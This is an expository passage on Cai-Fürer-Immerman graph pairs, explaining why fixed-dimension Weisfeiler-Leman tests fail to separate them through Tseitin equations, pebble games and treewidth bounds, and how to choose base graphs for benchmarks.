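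The original form has lower vertex degrees than the compact form, especially when the base graph has vertices of high degree. If the base graph is $d$-regular, each vertex in the compact form has $d \cdot 2^{d-2}$ neighbours, which is 6 for $d = 3$ and 40 for $d = 5$. In the original form, inner vertices have $d$ neighbours and outer vertices have $2^{d-2} + 1$. For $d = 5$, inner vertices therefore have 5 neighbours and outer vertices have 9. For $d = 3$, both have 3, so the whole graph is 3-regular. This makes the original form the right choice for claims about graphs of degree 3, such as the 1992 result that no fixed level of the hierarchy suffices even for them.

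The original form is also the one a builder is likely to find in existing collections of test graphs. *Finding graph isomorphisms in heated spaces in almost no time* (Najem and Mouawad, 2026) uses a series of CFI graphs from a public benchmark library. The smallest one listed, cfi-20, has 200 vertices, all of degree 3, and 300 edges, which matches the original form over a 3-regular base graph with 20 vertices. The next, cfi-22, has 220 vertices and 330 edges, so the number in the name is the number of vertices in the base graph. Comparing results across papers requires knowing which form each one uses, because a CFI graph with 80 vertices built from a 3-regular base graph has 20 base vertices in the compact form but only 8 in the original form.

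## Why a test of fixed dimension cannot separate the pair

The two graphs of a CFI pair encode two systems of linear equations, one with a solution and one without. A few additions modulo 2 show which is which. A Weisfeiler-Leman test of fixed dimension cannot carry out these additions, because it compares only a bounded number of vertices at a time, and over a well-connected base graph any selection that small is consistent with both systems.

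### One unknown per base edge, one equation per base vertex

Give every base edge $e$ an unknown bit $x_e$ and every base vertex $v$ a label $\lambda(v)$, which is 0 or 1. Each base vertex contributes one equation:

$$\sum_{e \in E(v)} x_e \equiv \lambda(v) \pmod 2.$$

The untwisted graph corresponds to the label 0 at every base vertex. The twisted graph has the label 1 at the base vertex whose sets have odd size, and 0 at the others. *The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction* (Pago, 2025) derives the graphs from these equations, which are known as a Tseitin system.

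In the compact form, the vertices of a gadget are the solutions of a single equation. The vertex $(v,S)$ represents the assignment of 1 to the edges in $S$ and 0 to the other edges at $v$. Two vertices in neighbouring gadgets are adjacent when they give the base edge between them the same value. A solution of the whole system consists of one vertex from each gadget, with the chosen vertices in neighbouring gadgets adjacent. These solutions are the copies of the base graph counted in the previous section, and only the untwisted graph contains such copies.

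Over $K_4$, with the label 1 at vertex 4, the twisted system is

$$\begin{aligned} x_{12}+x_{13}+x_{14} &\equiv 0\\ x_{12}+x_{23}+x_{24} &\equiv 0\\ x_{13}+x_{23}+x_{34} &\equiv 0\\ x_{14}+x_{24}+x_{34} &\equiv 1 \end{aligned}$$

Gaussian elimination removes one unknown at a time by adding equations. Adding the first equation to the second cancels $x_{12}$ and leaves $x_{13}+x_{14}+x_{23}+x_{24} \equiv 0$. Adding the third cancels $x_{13}$ and $x_{23}$ and leaves $x_{14}+x_{24}+x_{34} \equiv 0$, which contradicts the fourth. The sum of all four equations is $0 \equiv 1$. The same happens over every base graph, because each edge has two ends, so each unknown appears in exactly two equations. With the label 0 everywhere, setting every unknown to 0 is a solution. For $n$ equations in $m$ unknowns, elimination takes at most about $n^2m$ steps, so it is fast even for base graphs with thousands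 of vertices.

The contradiction does not belong to any particular vertex, because dropping the equation at any one base vertex $w$ leaves a system with a solution. To find one, we take a path from the vertex with label 1 to $w$ and set its edges to 1 and all other edges to 0. Each vertex inside the path then has two edges of value 1, the starting vertex has one, and only the equation at $w$ fails. Over $K_4$, setting $x_{14}=1$ and everything else to 0 satisfies the equations at 2, 3 and 4 and violates the one at 1. Moving the violated equation along a path is the same operation as moving the twist.

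Combining only a few of the equations does not produce the contradiction either. Adding the equations at a set $U$ of base vertices cancels every edge inside $U$ and leaves one equation about the edges that leave $U$. That equation can only be $0 \equiv 1$ if no edges leave $U$, which in a connected base graph means that $U$ contains every vertex. In a well-connected base graph, many edges leave any set of medium size, so the additions produce long equations before they reach $0 \equiv 1$. Elimination handles a long equation as easily as a short one, but a method that considers only a few unknowns at a time cannot represent it. *The pebbling comonad in finite model theory* (2017) calls equations modulo 2 the classical example of a problem that elimination solves in polynomial time and local consistency checks do not. These checks test whether the possible assignments to every $k$ unknowns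 fit together. Pago cites the result that on a grid whose sides are both longer than $k$, the checks do not detect that the system has no solution.

### Why the construction needs gadgets

A Weisfeiler-Leman test could separate the pair if the labels of the equations were visible. As Pago points out, counting logic can decide whether a Tseitin system has a solution by counting the equations with right-hand side 1, because there is no solution if that number is odd.

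Even and odd gadgets have the same structure, and swapping the names $a$ and $b$ in one outer pair turns one into the other, so a gadget's structure does not reveal its label. The labels can also be hidden in the equations themselves by giving each edge two complementary unknowns and writing each vertex's equation in every possible version. Half of the versions then have right-hand side 0 and half have 1, whatever the original label was. According to *Symmetric Proofs in the Ideal Proof System* (2025), counting logic with a bounded number of variables cannot distinguish the unsolvable CFI equations from the solvable ones for suitable base graphs.

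A program can still tell which graph of the pair it has been given. In the original form with colours, it names the two vertices of each outer pair $a$ and $b$ at random. It then counts the gadgets whose inner vertices each have an odd number of neighbours named $a$, and adds the number of base edges whose connections are crossed under these names. The graph is untwisted if the total is even and twisted if it is odd. The choice of names does not affect the result, because swapping the names in one pair changes the parity of one gadget and whether one connection is crossed, so the parity of the total stays the same. *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the harder case without colours.

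### The counting pebble game

To prove that a test fails on a pair, one has to show that no round of refinement ever produces a difference. The counting pebble game replaces the refinement with a contest between two players on two graphs. Spoiler tries to expose a difference between the graphs, and Duplicator tries to conceal it. They have $k$ pairs of pebbles, which start off the board. A move has four steps:

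1. Spoiler picks up one pair of pebbles and chooses a set $A$ of vertices in one of the graphs.
2. Duplicator chooses a set $B$ of the same size in the other graph.
3. Spoiler puts one pebble of the pair on a vertex in $B$.
4. Duplicator puts the other pebble on a vertex in $A$.

Spoiler wins if Duplicator cannot find a set of the right size, or if the pebbled vertices ever fail to match. For example, they fail to match if two of them are adjacent in one graph but their partners are not adjacent in the other, or if a vertex and its partner have different colours. Duplicator wins if the game goes on forever.

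With three pairs of pebbles, Spoiler can distinguish two triangles from a hexagon by choosing the corners of a triangle one at a time, because the hexagon contains no triangle. With two pairs, Duplicator can avoid losing. While one pair is on the board, each graph has one vertex under the pebble, two vertices adjacent to it and three others. Whatever set Spoiler chooses, Duplicator matches the number of vertices from each group and later answers with a vertex from the same group.

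The sets $A$ and $B$ let Spoiler count. If Spoiler could only point at two vertices at a time, he could not tell a star with three leaves from a star with four. With sets, he can choose all five vertices of the larger star, and Duplicator cannot match them because the smaller star has only four.

Cai and colleagues proved that Duplicator has a winning strategy with $k$ pairs exactly when the two graphs satisfy the same sentences of counting logic with $k$ variables. If they do, $k$-WL does not separate them for $k \geq 2$, and neither does $(k-1)$-FWL for $k \geq 3$. Cai and colleagues stated the result for $(k-1)$-FWL.

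In the proof, one move of the game corresponds to one round of refinement. Suppose that $k-1$ of the pairs lie on a tuple $\mathbf{u}$ in one graph and a tuple $\mathbf{v}$ in the other, and one pair is free. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have the same $(k-1)$-FWL colour after $t+1$ rounds, then by the definition of the test Duplicator can match the vertices $w$ of the first graph with the vertices $w'$ of the second so that $\mathbf{u}[w/i]$ and $\mathbf{v}[w'/i]$ have the same colour after $t$ rounds for every position $i$. Duplicator answers according to this matching. On the next move Spoiler has to pick up some pair, say the $i$-th, which leaves pebbles on the tuples $\mathbf{u}[w/i]$ and $\mathbf{v}[w'/i]$. These have the same colour after $t$ rounds, so Duplicator survives $t$ more moves.

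If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ first get different colours in round $t+1$, some combination of colours occurs for more vertices $w$ in one graph than in the other. Spoiler chooses as $A$ all the vertices with that combination in the graph where it occurs more often. Duplicator's set $B$ must then contain a vertex with a different combination, and Spoiler puts the pebble there. The $i$-th colours now differ for some $i$, so Spoiler picks up the $i$-th pair next and continues from a position that $t$ rounds of refinement already distinguish. The folklore test keeps the $k-1$ colours for each $w$ together because Spoiler decides which pair to pick up only after the pebble is on $w$.

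Pago uses a variant by Hella in which Duplicator announces a one-to-one matching of all vertices before Spoiler places the pebble. This variant always has the same winner as the 1992 game.

### How Duplicator keeps the twist out of reach

A *separator* of a graph is a set of vertices whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the graph's vertices. The middle vertex of a path is a separator, and so is the middle column of a grid. Cai and colleagues proved the following theorem.

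> If every separator of the base graph has at least $s+1$ vertices, then the two graphs of its CFI pair satisfy the same sentences of counting logic with $s$ variables.

In the numbering used in machine learning, $s$-WL does not separate the pair for $s \geq 2$. No network bounded by $s$-WL separates it either, whatever the network's weights and training data.

The proof describes a winning strategy for Duplicator with $s$ pairs of pebbles. We give each base vertex its own colour, which all vertices in its gadget inherit. The colours can only help Spoiler, so if Duplicator wins with them, Duplicator also wins without them. We use the compact form, but the same argument works for the original form.

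Duplicator relies on one-to-one matchings $f$ between the vertices of the untwisted and the twisted graph that map every gadget to its counterpart. No such $f$ is an isomorphism, since the graphs are not isomorphic, but some preserve adjacency between all gadgets except along a single base edge, where they map adjacent vertices to non-adjacent ones and vice versa. We say that such an $f$ has the twist at $g$ if $g$ is one end of this base edge. If $e$ and $e'$ are two base edges at $v$, we can move the twist from $e$ to $e'$ by replacing each set $S$ in the gadget of $v$ with $S \triangle \{e,e'\}$. This changes the matching only on the gadget of $v$.

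After any move, at most $s$ gadgets contain pebbles. The corresponding $s$ base vertices are too few to be a separator, so removing them leaves a connected piece $Q$ with more than half of the base vertices. Duplicator makes sure that the following condition holds after every move:

For every base vertex $g$ in $Q$, there is a matching that has its twist at $g$ and maps each pebbled vertex to the vertex under its partner pebble.

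Spoiler has not won while the condition holds, because the gadget of $g$ contains no pebbles and so no two pebbled vertices lie at opposite ends of the only base edge where the matching fails. The condition holds at the start, when there are no pebbles and the twist can be anywhere.

Now suppose that Spoiler picks up a pair and chooses a set $A$. Spoiler loses nothing by choosing vertices of one colour only, because Duplicator can always answer colour by colour. We may therefore assume that $A$ lies in a single gadget, that of the base vertex $w$. Duplicator proceeds as follows:

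1. **Find a safe place.** Once the new pebble is in the gadget of $w$, there will be a new large piece $Q'$ without pebbles. Since $Q$ and $Q'$ each contain more than half of the base vertices, they have at least one vertex $g$ in common.
2. **Answer with the matching for $g$.** By the condition, there is a matching $f$ that has the twist at $g$ and agrees with all the pebbles still on the board. If $A$ is in the untwisted graph, Duplicator chooses $B = f(A)$. When Spoiler puts a pebble on a vertex in $B$, Duplicator puts the other on the vertex in $A$ that $f$ maps to it. If $A$ is in the twisted graph, Duplicator uses $f$ in the other direction.
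3. **Restore the condition.** Let $h$ be any other vertex in $Q'$. A path inside $Q'$ leads from $g$ to $h$, and none of the gadgets along it contains a pebble. Duplicator moves the twist along this path, which changes $f$ only on those gadgets. The result is a matching with the twist at $h$ that still agrees with every pebble.

The condition holds again, so Duplicator can go on forever. Pago calls the route in the third step an escape path. The definition of a separator refers to half of the vertices because of the first step. Two smaller pieces might share no vertex, and then the twist could not move from one to the other.

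The proof shows that Spoiler cannot locate the twist from local information in any number of moves. Adding rounds of refinement, or layers to a network bounded by $s$-WL, therefore does not help to separate the pair, and only adding pebbles does.

### Counting gives Spoiler no advantage

Earlier lower bounds on the number of variables mostly came from random graphs. Cai and colleagues note that this method fails once the logic can count, because two variables with counting identify almost every graph. CFI pairs avoid this problem because they have no differences in number that Spoiler could exploit.

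Each of Duplicator's matchings replaces every set $S$ in a gadget with $S \triangle T$, where $T$ is the same set for the whole gadget. The partner of one vertex determines $T$, and so determines the partners of all the other vertices. In a gadget of degree 3, for example, if Duplicator matches the vertex with the empty set to the one with {1, 2}, then the vertex with {1, 3} must go to the one with {2, 3}. Spoiler therefore learns as much by choosing one vertex as by choosing all four, and any set of vertices in the gadget has an image of the same size.

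*Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* states that if the two coloured graphs of a CFI pair satisfy the same $k$-variable sentences without counting, they also satisfy the same $k$-variable sentences with counting. Without the colours, this is false for $k=2$, and nobody knows whether there are counterexamples for $k \geq 3$.

The colours are also of little use to Spoiler. Over a base graph of degree 3, at most four vertices share a colour, yet the number of variables needed has no upper limit. Cai and colleagues contrast this with graphs in which at most three vertices share a colour, where three variables are always enough. Vertex features that reveal which gadget a vertex belongs to would therefore not help a network bounded by $s$-WL separate the pair.

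### Three pebbles and four pebbles on $K_4$

The pair over $K_4$, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, is small enough that we can play the game on it by hand. To give the vertices of both graphs the same names, we use even sets in every gadget and put the twist on the base edge 34. In the twisted graph, a vertex in gadget 3 and a vertex in gadget 4 are adjacent when exactly one of their sets contains the edge 34.

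Spoiler plans to build a 4-clique, which exists only in the untwisted graph. In three moves, Spoiler chooses the vertices 1∅, 2∅ and 3∅ in the untwisted graph, and Duplicator answers with the vertices of the same names in the twisted graph. The three vertices are mutually adjacent in both graphs.

With four pairs of pebbles, Spoiler has one pair left and places a pebble on 4∅, which is adjacent to the other three pebbled vertices. Duplicator now needs a vertex in gadget 4 of the twisted graph that is adjacent to 1∅, 2∅ and 3∅. The set for that vertex would have to contain the edge to 3 but not the edges to 1 and 2. Gadget 4 only has vertices for sets of even size, so it has no such vertex, and Spoiler wins. Duplicator would have lost whatever its earlier answers, because the twisted graph has no 4-clique.

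With three pairs, Spoiler has to pick up a pebble before choosing 4∅. This removes one of the three requirements, and Duplicator always has an answer:

| Pebble that Spoiler picks up | Pebbles still on the board | Duplicator's answer to 4∅ | Gadget without pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1∅ | 2∅, 3∅ | 4{1,3} | 1 |
| 2∅ | 1∅, 3∅ | 4{2,3} | 2 |
| 3∅ | 1∅, 2∅ | 4∅ | 3 |

In the first row, the answer must omit the edge to 2 and contain the edge to 3, so the parity rule adds the edge to 1. This in effect moves the twist from edge 34 to edge 14. Spoiler could expose it there only with a pebble in gadget 1, but the pebble that was in that gadget is now in gadget 4.

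Duplicator can continue like this indefinitely. Whenever Spoiler picks up a pebble, at most two gadgets still contain a pebble, so at least two are free. Duplicator moves the twist to the base edge between two free gadgets, and Spoiler's next pebble can occupy only one end of that edge. 3-WL therefore does not separate the pair, as the counts of common neighbours already showed, but 4-WL does.

The separator theorem gives a much weaker bound for $K_4$. Removing two vertices leaves a piece with two vertices, exactly half of the graph, so $K_4$ has a separator of size 2 and the theorem applies only with $s = 1$. The bound is weak because the proof requires more than half of the base graph to be free for the twist, whereas on $K_4$ a single free vertex is enough. People who rely on separators to build a pair will therefore often underestimate how hard it is to distinguish. The exact threshold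 is the treewidth of the base graph, which is 3 for $K_4$.

*Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* describes the game as a chase on the base graph, in which the pebbles are cops and the twist is a robber. Cops move by helicopter, so the robber knows where a cop will land and can run before it does, but not through a vertex that another cop occupies. On $K_4$, three cops never catch the robber, because while one is in the air, the other two leave the robber a free vertex to run to. *Going Deep and Going Wide* (2023) turns the comparison into a proof by translating a winning strategy for the robber, move by move, into one for Duplicator.

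### The number of variables grows with the size of the graph

The remaining task is to find small base graphs with large separators. An $n \times n$ grid has $n^2$ vertices, and according to Pago, its separators have size of order $n$, the square root of the number of vertices. Expanders have much larger separators relative to their number of vertices. In an expander, every set $U$ with at most half of the vertices has at least $h|U|$ edges leaving it, for a constant $h > 0$ that does not depend on the size of the graph. There are infinite families of expanders in which every vertex has degree 3.

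A short calculation shows that separators of such a graph are large. Let the graph have $n$ vertices and a separator with $s$ vertices. The pieces that remain after removing the separator each have at most $n/2$ vertices, and one can always combine some of them into a set $U$ with at least $(n-s)/3$ and at most $n/2$ vertices. All edges that leave $U$ end in the separator. There are at least $h(n-s)/3$ of them, but the separator has room for at most $3s$, because its vertices have degree 3. Hence

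$$3s \geq \frac{h(n-s)}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \geq \frac{h}{9+h}\, n.$$

Every separator therefore contains at least a fixed fraction of the vertices. The CFI graphs have a fixed number of vertices for each base vertex, so the number of variables needed to distinguish them grows in proportion to their size. This gives the 1992 bound for graphs of degree 3, since the original form of the construction has degree 3 when the base graph does. No construction can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because $n$ variables are enough to describe any graph with $n$ vertices completely.

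The 1992 proof covers coloured graphs, with a separate colour for each gadget. The 1992 paper mentions that small additions to the graph can replace the colours. According to *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs*, however, a pair with about $k$ gadgets needs about $k$ different additions, which increases the number of vertices from the order of $k$ to at least the order of $k^2$. The lower bound for graphs with $n$ vertices then drops from the order of $n$ to the order of $\sqrt{n}$, and the degree rises above 3. *Some remarks* shows that the additions are unnecessary, because the two graphs remain non-isomorphic when the colours are simply deleted. They also remain indistinguishable, because Spoiler can no longer use the colours.

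Small separators make a graph easy for the same reason that large ones can make it hard. To identify a graph with a separator of size $s$, one can keep $s$ variables on the separator and describe the remaining pieces separately. Each piece has at most half of the vertices, and one can split it again in the same way. If every graph in a class that is closed under taking induced subgraphs has a separator of size at most $s(n)$, where $s(n)$ does not decrease with $n$, Cai and colleagues obtain an upper bound of

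$$3 + s(n) + s(n/2) + s(n/4) + \dots$$

variables, rounding the fractions down. For planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges and have separators of size $O(\sqrt{n})$, the sum is also $O(\sqrt{n})$. The paper left open whether planar graphs really need that many. They do not: later work showed that a fixed number of variables is enough for all of them.

### What the result settled

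The linear bound rules out a complete test for isomorphism with fixed or slowly growing dimension, even on graphs of bounded degree. At dimension $cn$, for some constant $c$, the test has to colour $n^{cn}$ tuples, which is hardly better than trying every matching between the two graphs' vertices.

This is a limit of the method and does not show that isomorphism is hard. Luks had already used group theory to give a polynomial-time algorithm for graphs of bounded degree, which include the CFI pairs over bases of degree 3. The coloured pairs in the 1992 paper have a linear-time canonical labelling algorithm. Babai's more recent quasipolynomial-time algorithm for general graphs uses Weisfeiler-Leman refinement as one component and group theory for what refinement leaves unresolved. A fixed dimension does suffice for many families of graphs, including planar graphs, which cover most molecules.

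Cai and colleagues also used the pairs to show that fixed-point logic with counting cannot express every graph property decidable in polynomial time. Fixed-point logic extends first-order logic with an operator that applies a definition repeatedly until nothing changes. Immerman and Vardi proved in the 1980s that, on structures whose elements have a linear order, it expresses exactly the properties that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. For graphs without an order, Immerman had proposed adding the ability to count. On graphs of any given size, each sentence of the resulting logic is equivalent to a sentence of counting logic whose number of variables does not depend on that size. No single sentence can therefore distinguish all CFI pairs, although the parity count described above does so in polynomial time. Earlier counterexamples to fixed-point logic had all been about counting,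 such as whether the number of edges is even. The CFI pairs revealed a different limitation. *A Finite-Model-Theoretic View on Propositional Proof Complexity* (2018) describes it as the inability of fixed-point logic with counting to define whether a linear system over a finite field has a solution.

Stronger logics can close this gap. Rank logic adds a matrix-rank operator, but *Separating Rank Logic from Polynomial Time* (2021) proved that it still misses some polynomial-time properties. Choiceless polynomial time computes with nested sets of vertices and never makes an arbitrary choice, such as which vertex of a pair to name $a$. Dawar, Richerby and Rossman (2006), in *Choiceless polynomial time, counting and the cai-fürer-immerman graphs*, showed that it can still express the CFI query, provided that the nesting depth has no fixed limit. Lichter and Schweitzer (2022), in *Choiceless Polynomial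 Time with Witnessed Symmetric Choice*, called it the only promising candidate left for a logic that captures polynomial time. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proposed separation of choiceless polynomial time with counting from polynomial time, which would rule out this candidate too. According to *Two Primes Suffice for Definable Graph Canonisation* (2026), Gurevich's 1988 question of whether any logic captures polynomial time on graphs without an order is still open.

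## Choosing a base graph to set the difficulty

The treewidth of the base graph determines which tests separate a CFI pair. If the treewidth is $t \geq 2$, $t$-WL does not separate the pair, but $(t+1)$-WL does. Building a pair of a given difficulty therefore requires a base graph of known treewidth. The resulting graphs should also be small, because the computation required by the higher tests rises steeply with the number of vertices.

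### Tree decompositions

A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. In the definition of Kiefer and Neuen (2019), in *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm to Decompose Graphs*, it has to satisfy two conditions:

1. For every edge of the graph, some bag contains both ends.
2. For every vertex of the graph, the bags that contain it form a connected, non-empty part of the tree.

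The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. Subtracting 1 gives trees a treewidth of 1, since a tree can be decomposed into bags of size 2, one for each edge.

Take the 3 × 3 grid, with its vertices numbered row by row from 1 to 9. The following bags, arranged in a path, decompose it:

$$\{1,2,3,4\} - \{2,3,4,5\} - \{3,4,5,6\} - \{4,5,6,7\} - \{5,6,7,8\} - \{6,7,8,9\}$$

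The numbers at the ends of an edge differ by 1 (in the same row) or by 3 (in the same column), so some bag of four consecutive numbers contains both. Each number appears only in consecutive bags. The largest bag has four vertices, so the treewidth of the grid is at most 3. The same construction with bags of $k+1$ consecutive vertices gives a $k \times k$ grid a decomposition of width $k$.

A decomposition proves only an upper bound on the treewidth. Proving that the treewidth is at least 3 requires a different argument, which uses a game.

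### Cops and a robber on the base graph

The game is the cops-and-robber game from the previous section. The robber stands on a vertex, and the cops start off the graph and can always see the robber. In each round, one cop announces a vertex and flies to it. Before that cop lands, the robber may run along any path that avoids the other cops. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber.

Four cops win on the 3 × 3 grid by following the bags. They first occupy 1, 2, 3 and 4, which leaves the robber somewhere among 5 to 9. The cop on 1 then flies to 5, the cop on 2 to 6, and so on. While one cop is in the air, the other three block every path back to the vertices already searched. The robber ends up on 9 with cops on 6 and 8, and the next cop to land catches it.

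Three cops cannot win. Consider these six connected sets of vertices:

$$\{1,2,4\},\ \{1,2,5\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{2,4,5\},\ \{3,6\},\ \{7,8,9\}.$$

Any two of these sets share a vertex or have an edge between them. Covering every set takes at least four cops: one for {3, 6}, one for {7, 8, 9} and two for the other four sets, since each of the vertices 1, 2, 4 and 5 is missing from one of those four. Three cops therefore always leave at least one set free, and the robber stays in a free set. When a cop announces where it will land next, there is a set that will be free after the landing. The two cops on the ground are outside both this set and the robber's current one, and the two sets overlap or are joined by an edge, so the robber can run from one to the other before the third cop lands.

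Seymour and Thomas (1993), in *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width*, proved that such evidence always exists. A *bramble* is a collection of connected subgraphs, any two of which intersect or are adjacent. The treewidth is the largest $k$ such that, for some bramble, no $k$ vertices hit every subgraph. The six sets above show that the grid has treewidth at least 3, and hence exactly 3. *Nondeterministic Graph Searching* states the result in terms of the game, where the number of searchers needed to catch a visible fugitive is the treewidth plus one.

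On a CFI pair, the twist corresponds to the robber and Spoiler's pebbles correspond to the cops, with a pebble anywhere in the gadget of $v$ counting as a cop on $v$. *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* makes this correspondence closer by putting the robber on an edge, where the cops catch it by occupying both ends. The same side wins in both versions of the game.

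### The exact rule

$k$-FWL corresponds to a game with $k+1$ pebbles, and $k+1$ cops catch the robber exactly when the treewidth is at most $k$. This gives the rule:

> $k$-FWL separates the CFI pair if and only if the base graph has treewidth at most $k$.

In the numbering used in machine learning, $k$-WL fails to separate a CFI pair exactly when the base graph has treewidth at least $k$, for every $k \geq 2$. A network bounded by $k$-WL cannot separate these pairs either. 1-WL has the same power as 2-WL, so it also fails when the treewidth is at least 2.

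Kiefer and Neuen credit the half of the rule about failure to Dawar and Richerby's *The Power of Counting Logics on Restricted Classes of Finite Structures* (2007). The proof improves on Duplicator's strategy from the previous section by moving the twist wherever the robber would go, instead of keeping it in the piece that holds more than half of the base graph.

The other half is that Spoiler wins whenever the cops do. *Compressing CFI Graphs* states that this follows from several published theorems together, but reports no known explicit reference for a direct proof. A parity argument gives a direct proof. We give each gadget its own colour, so Duplicator has to answer within the gadget that Spoiler chose. A pair of pebbles in the gadget of $v$ then matches a set $S$ with $S \triangle T_v$, where $T_v$ has an even number of elements. If $u$ and $v$ are neighbours in the base graph, the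 sets $T_u$ and $T_v$ either preserve adjacency between the two gadgets or reverse it. We call the base edge $uv$ broken if they reverse it. Spoiler wins once there are pebbles at both ends of a broken edge.

Let $R$ be a connected region of the base graph that contains no pebbles and whose neighbours all have pebbles. Duplicator has not yet fixed the sets $T_v$ inside $R$. Changing one of these sets switches an even number of edges between broken and unbroken, so the parity of the number of broken edges that touch $R$ depends only on the pebbles already on the board. At the start, $R$ is the whole base graph, and the parity is odd because there is one twist.

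Spoiler now puts a pebble in the gadget of a vertex $w$ in $R$, which splits the rest of $R$ into smaller regions. These regions and the edges from $w$ to older pebbles together contain an odd number of broken edges. If one of those edges to older pebbles is broken, Spoiler has won. Otherwise, some smaller region has an odd number of broken edges, and Spoiler continues there, reusing any pebbles that do not border on it. Duplicator's answer at $w$ determines which region that is, just as the robber chooses where to run. Spoiler can therefore copy the cops' moves until no region is left that could contain a broken edge.

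Lichter and colleagues state the rule for coloured graphs over base graphs of treewidth at least 2, for both forms of the construction. In the compact form, the rule also holds without colours. Deleting colours never helps a test, so $k$-FWL still fails on the pairs it cannot distinguish with colours. Two graphs are indistinguishable by $k$-FWL exactly when they have the same number of homomorphisms from every graph of treewidth at most $k$. Roberson showed that the base graph has more homomorphisms to the untwisted graph than to the twisted one, so if the base graph has treewidth at most $k$, $k$-FWL distinguishes the two even without colours.

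The rule uses the treewidth of the base graph. The CFI graphs' own treewidth is usually larger and does not determine the level. Kiefer and Neuen proved that $k$-FWL identifies every graph of treewidth at most $k$ for $k \geq 2$, so the CFI graphs over a base graph of treewidth $t \geq 3$ must have treewidth at least $t$. For an $n \times n$ grid, which has treewidth $n$, they found that the treewidth of the CFI graphs in their original form is at most $2n+5$. Computing the treewidth of the CFI pair instead of the base graph can therefore overstate the pair's difficulty by a factor of about two.

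### Why separators underestimate the difficulty

The 1992 theorem, which needs every separator of the base graph to have at least $s+1$ vertices, is a special case of the treewidth rule. Under that condition, removing any $s$ vertices leaves one piece with more than half of the graph's vertices. Any two of these pieces share a vertex, so they form a bramble that no $s$ vertices can hit, and the treewidth is at least $s$. The rule also covers graphs where the robber can escape without always staying in the piece that has more than half of the vertices.

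Removing vertices from the complete graph $K_n$ leaves a connected graph, so a separator must contain at least half of the vertices of $K_n$. The theorem of Cai and colleagues therefore applies only with $s = \lceil n/2 \rceil - 1$, while the treewidth is $n-1$. For $K_4$ this gives $s = 1$, as in the previous section. For $K_6$ the theorem covers 2-WL, while the true level is 5-WL.

On other graphs the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a $K_{10}$ shares one vertex with a 30-vertex cycle. Removing the shared vertex and the one opposite it on the cycle leaves pieces of 9, 14 and 14 vertices out of 39, so the graph has a separator of size 2 and $s$ is 1. The treewidth is 9, because the robber can stay in the $K_{10}$. The cycle adds 29 gadgets without increasing the difficulty. Subdividing a base edge also adds gadgets without increasing the difficulty, because it does not change the treewidth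 of a graph that contains a cycle.

### Complete base graphs

$K_n$ has treewidth $n-1$. A single bag with all $n$ vertices has width $n-1$, and $n-1$ cops always leave the robber a free vertex that is adjacent to wherever it is standing. Every base vertex has degree $n-1$, so its gadget in the compact form has $2^{n-2}$ vertices, and each graph of the pair has

$$n \cdot 2^{n-2}$$

vertices.

| Base graph | Treewidth | Vertices in each graph | Neighbours of each vertex | Strongest test that fails | Weakest test that separates |
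|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_3$ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1-WL (same as 2-WL) | 3-WL (2-FWL) |
| $K_4$ | 3 | 16 | 6 | 3-WL | 4-WL (3-FWL) |
| $K_5$ | 4 | 40 | 16 | 4-WL | 5-WL (4-FWL) |
| $K_6$ | 5 | 96 | 40 | 5-WL | 6-WL (5-FWL) |

For the first two rows, no other base graph gives a smaller compact pair at the same level, but from 4-WL onwards some do. One example is the Wagner graph, a ring of eight vertices in which each vertex is also joined to the one opposite. Its treewidth is 4, like that of $K_5$, but all its vertices have degree 3, so each gadget has only four vertices. The resulting pair has 32 vertices per graph instead of 40, and each vertex has 6 neighbours instead of 16. In NetworkX, `nx.circulant_graph(8, [1, 4])` produces the base graph.

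CFI graphs built from complete graphs grow quickly because a gadget doubles in size with every additional edge. Splitting the base vertices avoids this. A vertex of degree $d \geq 4$ becomes a path of $d-2$ vertices of degree 3 that share its edges between them, so it contributes $4(d-2)$ vertices to the compact form instead of $2^{d-1}$. The two counts are equal at degree 4, but at degree 6 splitting reduces 32 vertices to 16. Contracting the paths restores the original graph, and contracting edges never increases the treewidth, so the new base graph is at least as hard as the old one. Splitting all the vertices of $K_n$ gives a pair with $4n(n-3)$ vertices per graph. This may raise the treewidth above $n-1$, so anyone who needs the exact level has to recompute the treewidth.

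Complete base graphs also provide exactly one pair per level, which is a bigger drawback for benchmarks than their size. There is only one $K_n$ for each $n$, and twisting a different edge gives the same pair. A test set with dozens of pairs at one level needs a larger family of base graphs.

### Grids

A $k \times l$ grid has treewidth $\min(k,l)$. Its vertices have degree at most 4, so no gadget has more than eight vertices in the compact form. In a $k \times k$ grid, the $(k-2)^2$ inner vertices contribute 8 each, the $4(k-2)$ vertices along the sides 4 each, and the four corners 2 each:

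$$8(k-2)^2 + 16(k-2) + 8 = 8(k-1)^2.$$

| Test that has to fail | Complete graph | Complete graph with split vertices | Square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4-WL | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| 5-WL | 96 | 72 | 128 |
| 6-WL | 224 | 112 | 200 |
| 10-WL | 5,632 | 352 | 648 |

The entries give the number of vertices in each graph of the compact pair. Grids give larger pairs than complete graphs at low levels but smaller ones from 6-WL. Split complete graphs give smaller pairs than grids throughout, but grids are the natural choice for proofs because their treewidth is known without computation. Kiefer and Neuen use the $(k+1) \times (k+1)$ grid to build a pair that $k$-FWL cannot distinguish.

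Grids also let a builder vary the size of the pair without changing its WL level. 4-WL fails to separate the pair built over a 4 × 4 grid or the pair built over a 4 × 50 grid, and every higher level separates both. The longer grid can require many more rounds of refinement, however, so a network that separates only the 4 × 4 pair may have too few layers rather than too little expressive power.

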